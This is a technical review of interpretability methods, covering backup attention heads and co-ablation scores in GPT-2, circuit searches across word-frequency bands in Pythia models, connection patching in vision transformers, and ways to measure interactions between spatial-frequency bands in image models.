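In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-related heads that their intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. The backup heads already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, although Gong and colleagues call them dormant, and their response grew as more name movers were removed. Both findings fit a constant coupling between the name movers and the backups better than a switch that turns the backups on after an ablation. With either mechanism, the drop in performance after an ablation understates the ablated component's contribution.

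Nobody appears to have run a dose experiment on spatial frequency. An experimenter could move a pathway's activation in steps from its value on a photograph to its value on a copy with one frequency band scrambled, and measure how much later units contribute at each step. A steady change from the first step would indicate that the later units are constantly coupled to the pathway, while a sudden rise partway through would indicate that they act as a backup.

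### Finding backups by ablating twice

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, searches for components that matter more once a known pathway is gone. Let $z_0$ be the intact model's logits and $z_M$ the logits after ablating a set of components $M$. For a primary pathway $S$ and a possible backup $u$, the score is

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal E\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal E\big(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

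The first term is the effect of ablating $u$ when $S$ is already missing, and the second is its effect in the intact model. The size of a change in logits $v$ is

$$\mathcal E(v) = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_i p_i (v_i-\bar v)^2\Big], \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for answer $i$. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted towards the answers that the model considered likely. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and accordingly $\mathcal E$ is zero.

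In GPT-2 small, the score separated the eight known backups from the other 133 candidate heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model reached 0.665. Gong and colleagues also replaced the name movers with 16 other sets of three heads, matched for depth, damage to the task and size of the change in output. The AUC fell to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does.

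The evidence beyond this example is weaker. In 12 further tests covering four mechanisms, the scores agreed in direction with a direct measure of repair 11 times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, adding the heads that the method selected to an incomplete circuit always worked better than adding random ones. It worked better than adding the model's next most likely heads for the same job in five of the eight.

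An experimenter could adapt the method to spatial frequency by taking the suspected high-frequency pathway as $S$ and computing every other component's score twice, once on high-band photographs and once on low-band ones. A component that serves as a backup for fine detail should gain importance mainly on the high-band photographs. Repeating the procedure with matched controls in place of $S$ would show whether any equally damaging ablation exposes the same components.

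### Seventy-five circuits for one task

The most thorough study of circuits that only look specialised, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), concerns word frequency, not spatial frequency. It divides words into bands by how often they occur in a language model's training text. Its results are not evidence about vision, but its method and its warning about comparing circuits by structure alone also apply to vision models.

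In the copying task, the model saw five words, a target, ten distractors and the same five words again, and had to predict the target. Four conditions each drew all their words from one word-frequency band, and a fifth mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. Makou and colleagues matched the four bands for word length.

Makou and colleagues searched for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tries to remove a model's connections one at a time. It replaces a connection's activation with the one from a corrupted input, here one whose repeated words had been replaced with random ones. If the model's output probabilities barely change, the connection stays out. They ran the algorithm three times per condition, each time with new sequences, on five Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each of the 75 resulting circuits outperformed 100 random sets of connections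 of the same size, and removing any one circuit reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

The structural results suggested specialisation. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger than those for common words. The table gives the circuits' average accuracy and their overlaps, calculated as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them.

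| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

The last two columns show that, despite the differences in structure, a circuit found with one band worked almost as well on the others. In the models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. In a separate test that did not use the circuits, Makou and colleagues swapped internal activations between sequences from different bands. The model then produced the answer belonging to the inserted activation about as often as it did after swaps within a band, with a difference of at most 0.4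 percentage points.

Another of their measures is harder to interpret. They started with the connections common to all five conditions (the core) and added those they call specific to one band. Accuracy on the other bands rose by 81 to 97% as much as accuracy on that band. However, the gains on the original band match the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, while they report elsewhere that connections unique to one condition add almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have added every connection outside the core, including many that several bands share, which makes the high transfer less surprising. This problem does not affect the accuracies in the table.

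Coarse evaluation can hide how incomplete a circuit is. Many studies test a circuit with all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the search removed. This raised the common core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, with the largest increase in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

A method that never detects specialisation would have produced the same negative result, so Makou and colleagues built a positive control. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first word determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup on MLP blocks. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule,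 and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

This control shows that the method can detect two separate mechanisms, but not that it can detect weak specialisation. The cross-band test had 80% power only for an advantage of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Makou and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points for a circuit's own band in every model. They attribute it to the replacement values, because it disappeared with zero ablation and was no longer significant with mean ablation. But zero ablation left the three largest models near chance, so there was little accuracy to compare. With mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models rose to 5 to 7 points. The study rules out large differences between the bands' circuits better than it rules out small ones.

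A second task, subject-verb agreement, also showed broad transfer between bands. But its circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, so the size difference may be specific to the copying task.

### Patching single connections in a vision transformer

Żukowska and colleagues applied this kind of search to images. Their method, Vi-CD, uses each photograph as a clean input. The corrupted input is a copy in which an inpainting model has replaced the object with plausible background. Connections that carry only the background have similar activations on both images, so swapping one activation for the other has little effect and the search discards those connections.

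Write $r_u(x)$ for what component $u$ adds to the residual stream on the clean photograph, and $r_u(\tilde x)$ for what it adds on the corrupted copy. Each later component $v$ then receives

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u} \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde x)\,\big],$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, whereas this formula can change what one component receives and leave the others alone. In code, $r_u(x)$ has to be recomputed from the patched input to $u$. If it came unchanged from the clean run, only the connections leading directly to the output would matter.

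The search switches one connection at a time to its corrupted value and discards that connection if the correct class's logit changes by less than a set threshold. To keep the number of connections manageable, Żukowska and colleagues treat all the heads in an attention block as a single receiver, though each head still sends its output separately. At similar accuracy, their circuits were about a tenth the size of those from a faster gradient-based method.

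They also repeated the search 20 times per class with different photographs. Circuits for the same class overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8, and connections from attention heads varied the most. They interpret this as redundancy in the model. Makou and colleagues note that such variation could instead arise because the search is unstable, or because several minimal circuits do the same job without being independent routes. The overlap grew steadily as the number of photographs per search rose from 8 to 128, so the choice of photographs probably caused at least some of the variation.

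### A proposed cross-band test for spatial frequency

The following proposed procedure combines Vi-CD and the cross-band test to study spatial frequency. No published study appears to have tried it.

1. Pair each photograph $x$ with copies $\tilde x_b$ in which only band $b$ is phase-scrambled.
2. Measure the average margin $M$ of the correct class on both. If scrambling a band barely lowers the margin, leave that band out, because there is no loss to restore.
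3. Run the model on $\tilde x_b$, restore one connection to its clean value, and recompute everything downstream. Repeat for every connection.
4. Search for a circuit $C_b$ for each band by removing connections, as Vi-CD does.
5. Repeat the search at least three times with new photographs, and keep the connections that appear in most runs.
6. Test each circuit on photographs with every other band scrambled.

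The third step gives each connection a restoration score,

$$R_b(u\to v) = \frac{M(\tilde x_b \text{ with } u\to v \text{ restored}) - M(\tilde x_b)}{M(x)-M(\tilde x_b)}.$$

Patching near the output complements the search because it can reveal redundant routes. However, a high score for one frequency band does not by itself show that the circuit is selective for that band.

For the last step, let $M(C_b; x, \tilde x_{b'})$ be the margin when the connections in $C_b$ carry the clean signal and all the others carry activations from the copy with band $b'$ scrambled. The share of the lost margin that the circuit recovers is

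$$T_{b\to b'} = \frac{M(C_b; x, \tilde x_{b'}) - M(\tilde x_{b'})}{M(x)-M(\tilde x_{b'})}.$$

The invented values below show two possible outcomes.

| Circuit found with | Specialised: low band scrambled | Specialised: high band scrambled | Shared: low band scrambled | Shared: high band scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low band scrambled | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| High band scrambled | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

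The low-band and high-band circuits might share only 40% of their connections in both cases, so the overlap alone could not distinguish the two cases. A larger circuit is likely to recover more of any band, so the experimenter should compare circuits with equal numbers of connections and subtract the recovery that random circuits of that size achieve.

High transfer would not rule out specialisation on a smaller scale. A connection in ViT-B carries a vector of 768 numbers for each patch, and fine and coarse detail could occupy different directions in that vector. The two texture factors in InceptionV1, for example, are different combinations of channels in one layer, so a search that treated the layer's output as a single connection would find the same circuit for both. Makou and colleagues did not test for specialisation within a component. If two bands share a connection, the experimenter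 can restore only one direction within it and see whether the recovery becomes selective.

The test also needs a positive control. One option is to train a small network with two branches, one receiving only low frequencies and the other only high ones, on a task that requires both. After confirming the separation by ablating each branch, the experimenter would check that the procedure finds two circuits that do not transfer. Mixing increasing amounts of each band into the other branch would show how weak a specialisation the test can detect.

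Small effects take many photographs to detect. If a circuit's advantage on its own band has a standard deviation of 0.3 across photographs, detecting an average advantage of 0.02 with 80% power takes about $(2.8 \times 0.3/0.02)^2 \approx 1{,}760$ photographs, before allowing for variation between searches.

The same procedure can test for redundancy. After finding a circuit for the high band, the experimenter holds its connections at their corrupted values and searches the remaining connections. If a second circuit restores much of the lost margin, the model has another route for that band.

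## Interactions between frequency bands

Scrambling or removing one frequency band at a time shows what a model loses without that band. Networks also use some signals that exist only when two bands appear together, and single-band tests can miss these completely.

Sharp edges are the most common case of interaction between frequency bands. A pattern of sharp-edged stripes at 7 cpi contains waves at 7, 21, 35 cpi and higher odd multiples of 7, with the first three amplitudes in the ratio 1 : 1/3 : 1/5. In an image made from only the first two waves, both rise with equal slopes at an edge, so the edge is twice as steep as either wave would make it alone. Shifting the 21 cpi wave by half its cycle makes the slopes cancel and flattens the edge, although the image still contains the same frequencies at the same amplitudes.

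Suppose a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.5)$, where $s$ is the slope at the edge and each wave contributes 1. The unit's activation is 0.5 for the aligned pair and zero for the shifted pair or either wave alone. An experimenter who tested the bands separately would conclude that the unit responds to neither.

### Frequencies that are not in the image

Nonlinear units can also produce frequencies that the image does not contain. Let $a = 2\pi\cdot 20x$ and $b = 2\pi\cdot 24x$, where $x$ runs from 0 to 1 across the image, so that $\cos a$ and $\cos b$ are waves at 20 and 24 cpi. Squaring their sum gives

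$$(\cos a + \cos b)^2 = 1 + \tfrac12\cos 2a + \tfrac12\cos 2b + \cos(a-b) + \cos(a+b).$$

The last two terms are waves at 4 and 44 cpi. Squaring either input wave alone produces a constant and a wave at 40 or 48 cpi, so the 4 and 44 cpi components appear only when the sum of the two inputs is squared.

A later unit tuned to 4 cpi will therefore respond to an image with nothing below 20 cpi. The two waves drift in and out of step, so the fine pattern fades and returns four times across the image, and the unit's response shows where that pattern is strongest. Single gratings would not reveal this behaviour because their contrast is the same everywhere. A photograph filtered to 14–28 cpi would, but the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the unit has a second preferred frequency. Ablating the early units tuned to 20 cpi would also silence the later unit, so they belong to one pathway despite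 their different tuning.

Most image classifiers use a ReLU or something similar instead of squaring, with much the same result. *Image classification in frequency domain with 2SReLU* (2020) shows that a ReLU weakens a sine wave and adds both a constant and the wave's even harmonics (waves at two, four, six and so on times its frequency). For a wave of amplitude 1, the constant is 0.32, the original wave's amplitude drops to 0.5 and the second harmonic's amplitude is 0.21. A ReLU applied to the sum of the 20 and 24 cpi waves produces components at 4 and 44 cpi, each with an amplitude of 0.27.

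The new harmonics can alias even in a layer without a stride. The same paper points out that aliasing begins when the input frequency exceeds a quarter of the sampling rate, which is 56 cpi on a grid of 224 samples. A 100 cpi wave has its second harmonic at 200 cpi, which the grid represents as 24 cpi. A stride of 4 reduces the grid to 56 samples and the limit to 14 cpi.

Kechris, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *DC is all you need*, found that the constant also helps a convolutional network extract features related to the frequency content of its input. A ReLU changes a filter's average output from zero to a positive value that grows with the strength of the filter's preferred frequency. Later layers can then use this average to detect how much fine texture the input contains, even when their own input no longer has any fine structure. Keeping only the high frequencies in a layer's activation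 map would remove this signal, so the experimenter should control frequency in the input image instead.

### Measuring the interaction between two bands

Let $v(S)$ be the score when the image contains only the bands in $S$. The score may be a unit's activation or the model's margin for the correct class. For a low band $L$ and a high band $H$, the interaction is

$$I = v(LH) - v(L) - v(H) + v(\text{none}).$$

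The last term is the baseline, the score for a plain grey image. $v(L)$ and $v(H)$ each include it, so subtracting both removes it twice, and the formula adds it back once.

Suppose the four scores are 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The interaction is 0.3, so 0.3 of the 0.8 response to the full image appears only when both bands are present. A negative interaction means that the bands carry overlapping information or that one suppresses the other.

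The experimenter can divide the full score of 0.8 between the bands using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each band adds to the score over every order in which the bands can be added. The low band adds 0.3 if it comes first and $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. The high band adds 0.2 or 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0.35. Each band's Shapley value equals its solo score plus half the interaction.

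Shapley values therefore hide the interaction itself. In these three invented cases, the bands have the same Shapley values but combine in different ways.

| Case | $v(L)$ | $v(H)$ | $v(LH)$ | Interaction | Shapley values (low, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bands reinforce each other | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.45, 0.35 |
| Bands add up | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.45, 0.35 |
| Bands are largely redundant | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.45, 0.35 |

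In the third case, removing the high band lowers the score by only 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the first.

In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) apply the same four-term formula to vectors of outputs, then divide the length of the resulting vector by the length of the intact output. An experimenter could use this ratio to measure interactions in a whole layer, but it has no sign, so it can't distinguish reinforcement from suppression. Singhvi and colleagues measured interactions between pixels, not bands. They found that pixels near object edges interacted less with their neighbours than other pixels did. They associate edges with the lowest frequencies, but a sharp edge also contains high frequencies, so we can't infer much from this finding about how bands interact.

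### Does ablating the pathway remove the interaction?

To test whether a pathway combines two bands, the experimenter ablates the pathway and measures all four scores again. The table shows three possible outcomes for the first invented case.

| Condition | $v(L)$ | $v(H)$ | $v(LH)$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Ablated pathway combined the bands | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
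| Ablated pathway carried the high band | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Ablation halved every response | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The interaction is gone in both the second and third rows, but the single-band responses survive only in the second. A claim that a pathway compares fine detail with coarse structure requires the second row's result and a smaller effect from matched controls. In the last row, the interaction has shrunk only because all the responses have shrunk.

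The same measurement could settle the open question of whether InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors need a pattern on both sides of their window. Suppose fine texture on one side and a coarse pattern on the other each contribute 0.3 to a detector's input. If the detector's constant $b_d$ is 0, its activation is 0.3 for either side alone and 0.6 for both, so there is no interaction. If $b_d$ is −0.4, neither side alone activates the detector, but both together produce an activation of 0.2, all of which is due to interaction.

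### Shapley values for a whole spectrum

With more than two bands, the score depends on which others are present. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, test every combination. Their method, I-ASIDE, divides the spectrum into $M$ bands and makes $2^M$ versions of each photograph, one for each set of bands that could be present. The version for set $S$ is

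$$x_S = \mathcal F^{-1}\big[T_S\,\mathcal F(x) + (1-T_S)\,\beta_0\big],$$

where $T_S$ is 1 at frequencies in the chosen bands and 0 elsewhere, and $\beta_0$ is the baseline that fills in for the missing bands.

Each set's score is the log of the probability $Q$ that the model gives to the correct label $y$, averaged over photographs and measured relative to an image with no bands:

$$v(S) = \mathbb E\big[\log Q(y \mid x_S)\big] - \mathbb E\big[\log Q(y \mid x_\varnothing)\big].$$

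The Shapley value of band $i$ is then

$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{1}{M}\binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The weights give every set size the same total influence. The bands' values add up to the score for the full image. A band that never changes the score gets a value of zero, and two bands that always contribute equally get equal values.

Luo and colleagues used eight bands and 200 photographs, which requires 51,200 filtered images per model. Each additional band doubles that number. If the eight bands are equally wide, each spans 14 cpi on a 224-pixel input. The lowest band then covers four octaves, while the top four together cover one. An experimenter testing a claim about octaves could instead use seven one-octave bands, which need 128 versions of each photograph rather than 256. The bands also have hard, square edges, like Gavrikov and Keuper's filters,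 so they let in higher diagonal frequencies and can add ringing.

Luo and colleagues used zero as the baseline. They also tried random noise and the corresponding frequencies of another photograph, and all three baselines gave similar results in a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNet. With a zero baseline, removing the lowest band also removes the image's mean brightness, so some of that band's apparent importance may come from restoring normal brightness. Experimenters can prevent this by keeping the mean in every version of the image.

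Importance varied across frequency bands in trained networks but was roughly uniform in networks with random weights. Vision transformers relied more on low frequencies than most convolutional networks did. Luo and colleagues also trained three networks on Caltech101, a set of labelled photographs, after replacing between 20% and 100% of the labels with random ones. The networks' bias toward low frequencies weakened as the share of random labels rose.

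Luo and colleagues also condensed each model's distribution into a robustness score, which correlated with the model's resistance to image corruption and adversarial attack. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The score gives each band 0.75 times the weight of the band below, and they chose 0.75 because it gave the best correlation with robustness. The formula also takes an absolute value, so a model that relied entirely on the highest band would score 0.30 and one that used all bands equally would score 0, even though the first should be less robust by their own reasoning.

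I-ASIDE does not report interactions, but the scores it collects are enough to calculate them. For bands $i$ and $j$, the experimenter applies the four-term formula against every background $S$ of other bands and averages the results:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \not\ni i,j} \frac{1}{M-1}\binom{M-2}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\big].$$

Eight bands form 28 pairs, each with 64 backgrounds, and computing their interactions doesn't require running the model again. The spread over backgrounds matters as much as the average, because two bands may reinforce each other on a grey background but be redundant in a nearly complete photograph. Nobody appears to have published this analysis. Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), includes I-ASIDE and a chapter on how frequency relates to a network's sensitivity to small input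 changes, but does not extend I-ASIDE to interactions.

### Masking and divisive normalisation

A faint pattern is harder to see on top of a strong one, especially if the two have similar frequencies and orientations. Vision scientists call this masking, and they often explain it with divisive normalisation, in which the activity of a group of neurons reduces the response of each member. Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019), in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, use a standard form of the equation. For a unit $i$ whose linear filter has the output $y_i$, the response is

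$$x_i = \mathrm{sign}(y_i)\,\frac{e_i}{b_i + \sum_j H_{ij}\,e_j}, \qquad e_i = |y_i|^{\gamma}.$$

The weight $H_{ij}$ sets how strongly unit $j$ suppresses unit $i$. The constant $b_i$ keeps the denominator above zero and sets the level at which suppression starts to matter.

Suppose a high-frequency unit has $e = 1$ for a fine grating, with $b = 1$ and a weight of 1 on its own activity. The fine grating alone produces a response of $1/(1+1) = 0.5$. Adding a coarse grating that gives $e = 2$ in a low-frequency unit, also with a weight of 1, reduces the response to $1/(1+1+2) = 0.25$. The coarse grating alone produces no response, so the interaction is −0.25. If the weight between the units were zero, the interaction would be zero.

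Real neurons often show strong suppression of this kind. A visual cortical neuron's response to several stimuli together is typically close to the average of its responses to each one (Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean, 2023, *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*). If the separate responses are 0.3 and 0.2, a joint response equal to their average is 0.25, and the interaction is −0.25.

Rescaling each patch's vector in a vision transformer has a similar effect. Suppose the high band (fine detail) contributes 3 to one coordinate of the vector and the low band (coarse structure) contributes 4 to another. If the model divides the vector by its length, the first coordinate is 1 when the high band appears alone and $3/5 = 0.6$ when both bands appear. Any band can weaken any other in this way, so masking between two bands in a transformer is evidence of a frequency circuit only if the suppression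 depends on which frequencies the experimenter adds.

The largest test of masking in vision models is in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It compared 45 models' features for an image containing only a mask with their features for the same image plus a Gabor patch. One mask was a grating at the patch's frequency, about 7.5 cpi. The other was noise extending up to about 45 cpi, with a patch at about 4.5 cpi. The test therefore did not isolate the effect of one frequency band on another. As mask contrast rose, the patch contrast needed for detection rose at roughly the same rate in some versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) as it does in people. These models matched people much less well at detecting faint patterns on a plain background.

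Part of the masking may come from the measure. Cai and colleagues defined the difference between two images as the angle between their feature vectors, which they chose because it agreed best with human data. Suppose a purely linear model represents the patch as a vector of length 3, at right angles to the mask's vector. Adding the patch turns a mask vector of length 4 by 37 degrees, but one of length 8 by only 21 degrees. The patch seems harder to detect against the stronger mask, although the model's response to the patch hasn't changed. Measuring the length of the difference between the two vectors would avoid this artefact. To test masking between bands, the experimenter would also keep the patch at one frequency and step the mask through the other frequencies.

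### A model that predicted ratings but not masking

Tests on photographs may not reveal that a model handles interactions between frequency bands badly. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues showed this with a model of human vision that adjusts brightness and contrast, separates the image by frequency and orientation, and then applies divisive normalisation. In the last step, units suppressed only other units that preferred the same frequency and orientation. The model, which they had fitted to people's ratings of distorted photographs, still predicted those ratings better than SSIM, a widely used measure of image quality.

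Martinez-Garcia and colleagues then tested the model on simple patterns. People see a fine pattern more easily on a coarse background than on a fine one, but in the model both backgrounds reduced the response to the fine pattern by the same amount. The coarse background probably suppressed the response too much because the model's earlier steps normalise contrast before it separates the frequencies. The team attributes the failure to the database used for fitting, which had too few examples of one frequency masking another to influence the fit.

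Martinez-Garcia and colleagues first allowed suppression between units whose preferred frequencies differed by about an octave and whose orientations differed by about 30 degrees, but this did not fix the failure. They then used the simple patterns to identify which parameters to change. They reduced the constants $b_i$, most of all for high-frequency units, and lowered the weight of low-frequency units in the suppression.

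Such changes alone would have upset the balance between the responses to low and high frequencies, which the model needs to predict the ratings, so they also multiplied each unit's response by a constant that keeps its response to typical photographs fixed. The repaired model suppressed the fine pattern more on fine backgrounds, as it should, and predicted the ratings about as well as before.

Martinez-Garcia and colleagues tuned the repaired model by hand and checked it against visible trends rather than measured thresholds, so it may not be accurate for other patterns. The evidence that the original model fails is stronger. Two models can predict people's judgements of photographs equally well but differ on whether coarse structure masks fine detail. An experimenter who proposes a frequency circuit should therefore check its predictions on pairs of gratings as well as photographs.

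### Evidence for tuned suppression in macaques

Suppression that depends on spatial frequency occurs in brains, but its effect may be modest. *Spatial frequency selectivity in macaque LGN and V1* (Levy, 2023) reports recordings from 166 neurons in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised macaques viewing single gratings and mixtures of gratings. In the masking experiments, suppression was usually strongest when the added grating was at or below a neuron's preferred frequency.

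Levy fitted two models to each neuron's responses. In both, a pool of units covering a wide range of frequencies suppressed the neuron. The units had equal weights in the first model, while in the second their weights could vary with frequency. On data held out from the fit, the variable-weight model did better for 81% of neurons, but its median error was only 2.58% lower. The equal-weight model explained a median of 75% of the variance in the responses. Suppression was stronger below the preferred frequency than above it in 57% of neurons.

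To run the same comparison on a network, the experimenter would record a unit's responses to pairs of gratings, fit both models and compare their errors on pairs left out of the fit. If equal weights predict the responses just as well, general gain control is the simpler explanation. Levy also fitted a third model, whose weights followed the neuron's tuning. It reduced the median error by 1.84%, so a unit's suppression may depend on frequency without a separate mechanism to set the weights.

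### Hybrid images

A hybrid image combines the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. If the photographs show different objects, the model's output indicates which band had more influence. A hybrid contains every frequency, so its spectrum looks much like that of an ordinary photograph, unlike the spectrum of a band-pass image.

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, used hybrid images to study networks that resist corruption and adversarial attack. Each hybrid combined the waves up to a mixing frequency $f_{\text{mix}}$ from one photograph with the remaining waves from a photograph of another class. As $f_{\text{mix}}$ rises, the first photograph supplies more of the hybrid and the model predicts its class more often. The *reversal frequency* is the $f_{\text{mix}}$ at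 which the model is equally likely to predict either class. A low reversal frequency means that a few coarse waves are enough to outweigh all the finer ones.

The first experiment used networks trained to classify small greyscale photographs. One had also learned to represent similarities between photographs as the mouse visual cortex does. Its reversal frequency was 0.371 of the Nyquist limit, compared with 0.528 for an ordinary network, or about 5.9 and 8.4 cycles per image on these 32-pixel images. In a second experiment, with monkey data and 64-pixel images, the values were closer, at about 12.0 and 13.6 cycles per image.

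On small images, networks that other researchers had made robust by different methods also had lower reversal frequencies than ordinary networks. The pattern was less consistent on ImageNet, where the adversarially trained networks had low reversal frequencies but handled common corruptions worse than an ordinary network. Li and colleagues suggest that the adversarially trained networks' poor accuracy on clean images explains this.

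Li and colleagues found that a fixed blur in front of a network also made it more robust, which they take as support for their view that relying on low frequencies helps make networks robust. But when Shao and colleagues used training images to push networks towards the lowest frequencies, robustness improved modestly at most. A fixed blur weakens any high-frequency perturbation before it reaches the network, whereas a network trained to rely on low frequencies still receives the perturbation in full. The benefit of blurring may therefore come from filtering the perturbation, even if the network's reliance on low frequencies contributes little.

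The reversal frequency also doesn't measure how well the model recognises either object. At that frequency, the two classes could each have a probability of 0.45 or of 0.05. Probabilities of 0.05 would suggest that the model depends on edges that line up across both bands, because the edges of the two photographs don't. To test this, the experimenter can make hybrids from two photographs of the same class. Both bands then favour the same answer, so a drop in the margin compared with intact photographs indicates how much the model depends on alignment between the bands.

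Hybrids are also useful in ablation experiments. If a pathway carries high-frequency evidence to the output, ablating it should lower the logit for the fine-detail object and leave the logit for the coarse object nearly unchanged. Since both objects are in every image, an ablation that weakens recognition overall is less likely to look selective. The experimenter should also swap which photograph supplies which band, in case one object is easier to recognise.

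### Output scale and added contrast

Whether two bands interact can depend on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose a model chooses between two classes, and each band adds 2 to the logit margin for the correct class. The table gives the same four results on three scales.

| Scale | No bands | Low only | High only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | −3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
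| Probability | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 | +0.24 |
| Log probability | −3.05 | −1.31 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.74 |

The bands seem independent on the first scale, cooperative on the second and redundant on the third. Even on one scale, the interaction can depend on the margin with no bands. If that margin were 0 instead of −3, the interaction in probability would be −0.28. A change of scale can also hide an interaction. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 have no interaction, but the corresponding margins have an interaction of −0.50.

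The output scale matters when comparing studies, because Luo and colleagues score log probabilities, whereas Singhvi and colleagues convert their language models' outputs to probabilities. For a claim about a network's internal processing, the logit margin is usually better, since the final layer produces logits by adding up contributions. For a single unit, the experimenter can compare the interaction before and after the unit's ReLU. If the interaction appears only afterwards, the unit's own threshold created it.

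If adding the high band raises the score when the low band is present but lowers it when the low band is absent, no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can make the effects of the two bands additive. This kind of interaction is much stronger evidence that a network compares the bands than one that such a rescaling could remove.

Contrast is a confound because adding a second band to an image raises its total contrast. If each band has a contrast of 0.1, measured as a standard deviation, the combined image has a contrast of 0.141. A unit whose response equals the total contrast, whatever the frequency, would show an interaction of $0.141 - 0.1 - 0.1 = -0.059$. Scaling the combined image back to a contrast of 0.1 doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces each band to 71% of the strength it had alone.

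In one of Levy's experiments, the contrasts of the gratings added up to the same total whether the stimulus contained one grating or nine. This limits the peak contrast, but the standard deviation falls as the number of gratings rises. Two gratings, each at half contrast, together have 71% of the standard deviation of one at full contrast. No single rule keeps both the total contrast and the strength of each band constant, so the experimenter should vary the contrast of each band independently and fit a model of the unit's response to all the combinations.

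Two further images help to identify the source of an interaction. In the first, the experimenter replaces the high band with a different band of equal contrast. If the interaction stays the same, it probably reflects general gain control. In the second, the experimenter scrambles the phases of the high band and leaves the low band intact, which destroys the alignment between them. If the interaction disappears, it depends on structure such as edges. If it survives scrambling but changes when the high band is replaced, it is consistent with a pathway that compares the amounts of fine and coarse texture.
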